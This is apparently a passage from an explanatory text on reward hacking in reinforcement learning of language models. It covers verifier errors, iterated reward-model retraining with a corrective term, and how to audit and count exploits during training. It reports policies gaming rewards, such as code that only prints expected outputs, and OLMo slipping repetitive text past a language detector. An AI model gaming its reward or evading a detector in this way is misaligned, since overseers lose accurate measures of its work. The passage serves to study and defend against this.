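At the lower learning rate, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the individual answers removed. Most of that gap also appeared in the control policy, so it came mainly from how often the starting model gave each kind of answer. At the higher rate, shared parameters seem to account for about 32 points of the 38-point gap (95% interval 16 to 48). The average verifier reward was at least 0.973 in all four cases, so monitoring it would not have revealed the differences in accuracy.

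Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives on many prompts. A team could do this before training by sampling the starting model and grouping its accepted wrong answers by type. As with the other results from this task, it is unknown how much this would help in a real system.

### Retraining a learned reward

When the proxy is a learned reward model, the designer can collect new judgements and retrain it as the policy changes. Learning a reward from human preferences goes back to Christiano and colleagues (2017), and later researchers extended the method to language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data reduce over-optimisation of a fixed reward model, but that scaling up isn't always feasible.

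Retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses uses on-policy sampling to correct the reward. In the running example, 100 new judgements would include about one exploit at the start and about 50 once the exploit's share had reached 50%. Because the judgements concentrate on whatever the policy has begun to do, they can correct the reward model's errors just as new returns correct a critic's overestimates. But the judges have to recognise the exploit, because if the printed outputs fool them too, retraining will reinforce the error.

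*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round as the reward models better matched the true preferences, but the improvements also shrank. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried over more from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This fits the earlier calculation that a late repair leaves few good responses to reinforce.

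Retraining can also make things worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a process in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting data reinforces that error. The policy gradient treats the current reward model as fixed, the same omission that affects policies in environments that respond to them. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term, which accounts for how the policy's responses will change the next reward model. A simplified version adds this correction to a response's score:

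−c (r − U) |∇r|²

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward, c sets the strength, and |∇r| measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the score of an overrated response and raises that of an underrated one. In the running example, the exploit is overrated by 1.0, so it loses its lead of 0.2 once c|∇r|² is above 0.2.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this first on an artificial problem where the true reward was known, using a small neural network as the reward model. Under ordinary retraining, the policy moved towards the best action and then drifted away. With the correction, it reached the best action and stayed there. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could help considerably even without the correction. For example, a reward model whose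 only input is the fraction of tests passed can't learn to distinguish a perfect program from one that prints the expected outputs, however many judgements it is trained on.

The correction requires the true reward, which is normally unavailable. A second version estimates the error from how much the latest retraining changed a response's score. If the score fell, the response had probably been overrated.

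They tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, with another small language model supplying the "true" preferences. A separate model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using score changes, against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 |

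The first version's advantage is hard to interpret because that version also used the true preferences to choose which responses to train on, while ordinary retraining used them only to train the reward model. The second version is a fairer test, and its advantage was small. The researchers also deliberately limited the reward model by retraining only its final layer. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any dataset, which isn't true of large neural networks.

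### What to monitor

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how a run will end, as the arithmetic and multiplication tasks showed. During training, it is more useful to track the true reward on audited samples, the hacked share, and the frequency of suspect features.

The audited samples should include rejected as well as accepted responses. Otherwise, the audit would miss correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the estimate of true reward would be inaccurate. Reporting exploits as a share of all responses also helps, because the hacked share can fall while exploits become more common. If a verifier accepts 20% of responses and half of those are wrong, exploits make up 10% of all responses. If it later accepts 80% and a quarter of those are wrong, the hacked share has halved but exploits make up 20% of all responses. Separate figures for each prompt, or for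 groups of similar prompts, avoid the misleading pooled averages described earlier.

Random audits can find new exploits, but tracking their growth requires automated counts. An audit of 300 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that appears in 1% of responses. It can't reliably show whether that share has doubled, because the expected number of examples only rises from 3 to 6. Once the exploit is known, a simple program can check every response for its typical features, such as code that consists only of print statements. Over 100 batches of 64 responses, the same doubling would raise the expected count from 64 to 128, which is easy to distinguish from chance. The count should stay out of the reward, since the policy could learn to evade the detector, as OLMo did when it got repetitive words past the language detector.

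The checks also have to be frequent. In the running example, under the plain gradient with a learning rate of 0.4, the exploit goes from 10% to 90% of responses in about 165 updates. A team that audited every 200 updates could find the exploit in less than 10% of responses at one audit and more than 90% at the next.
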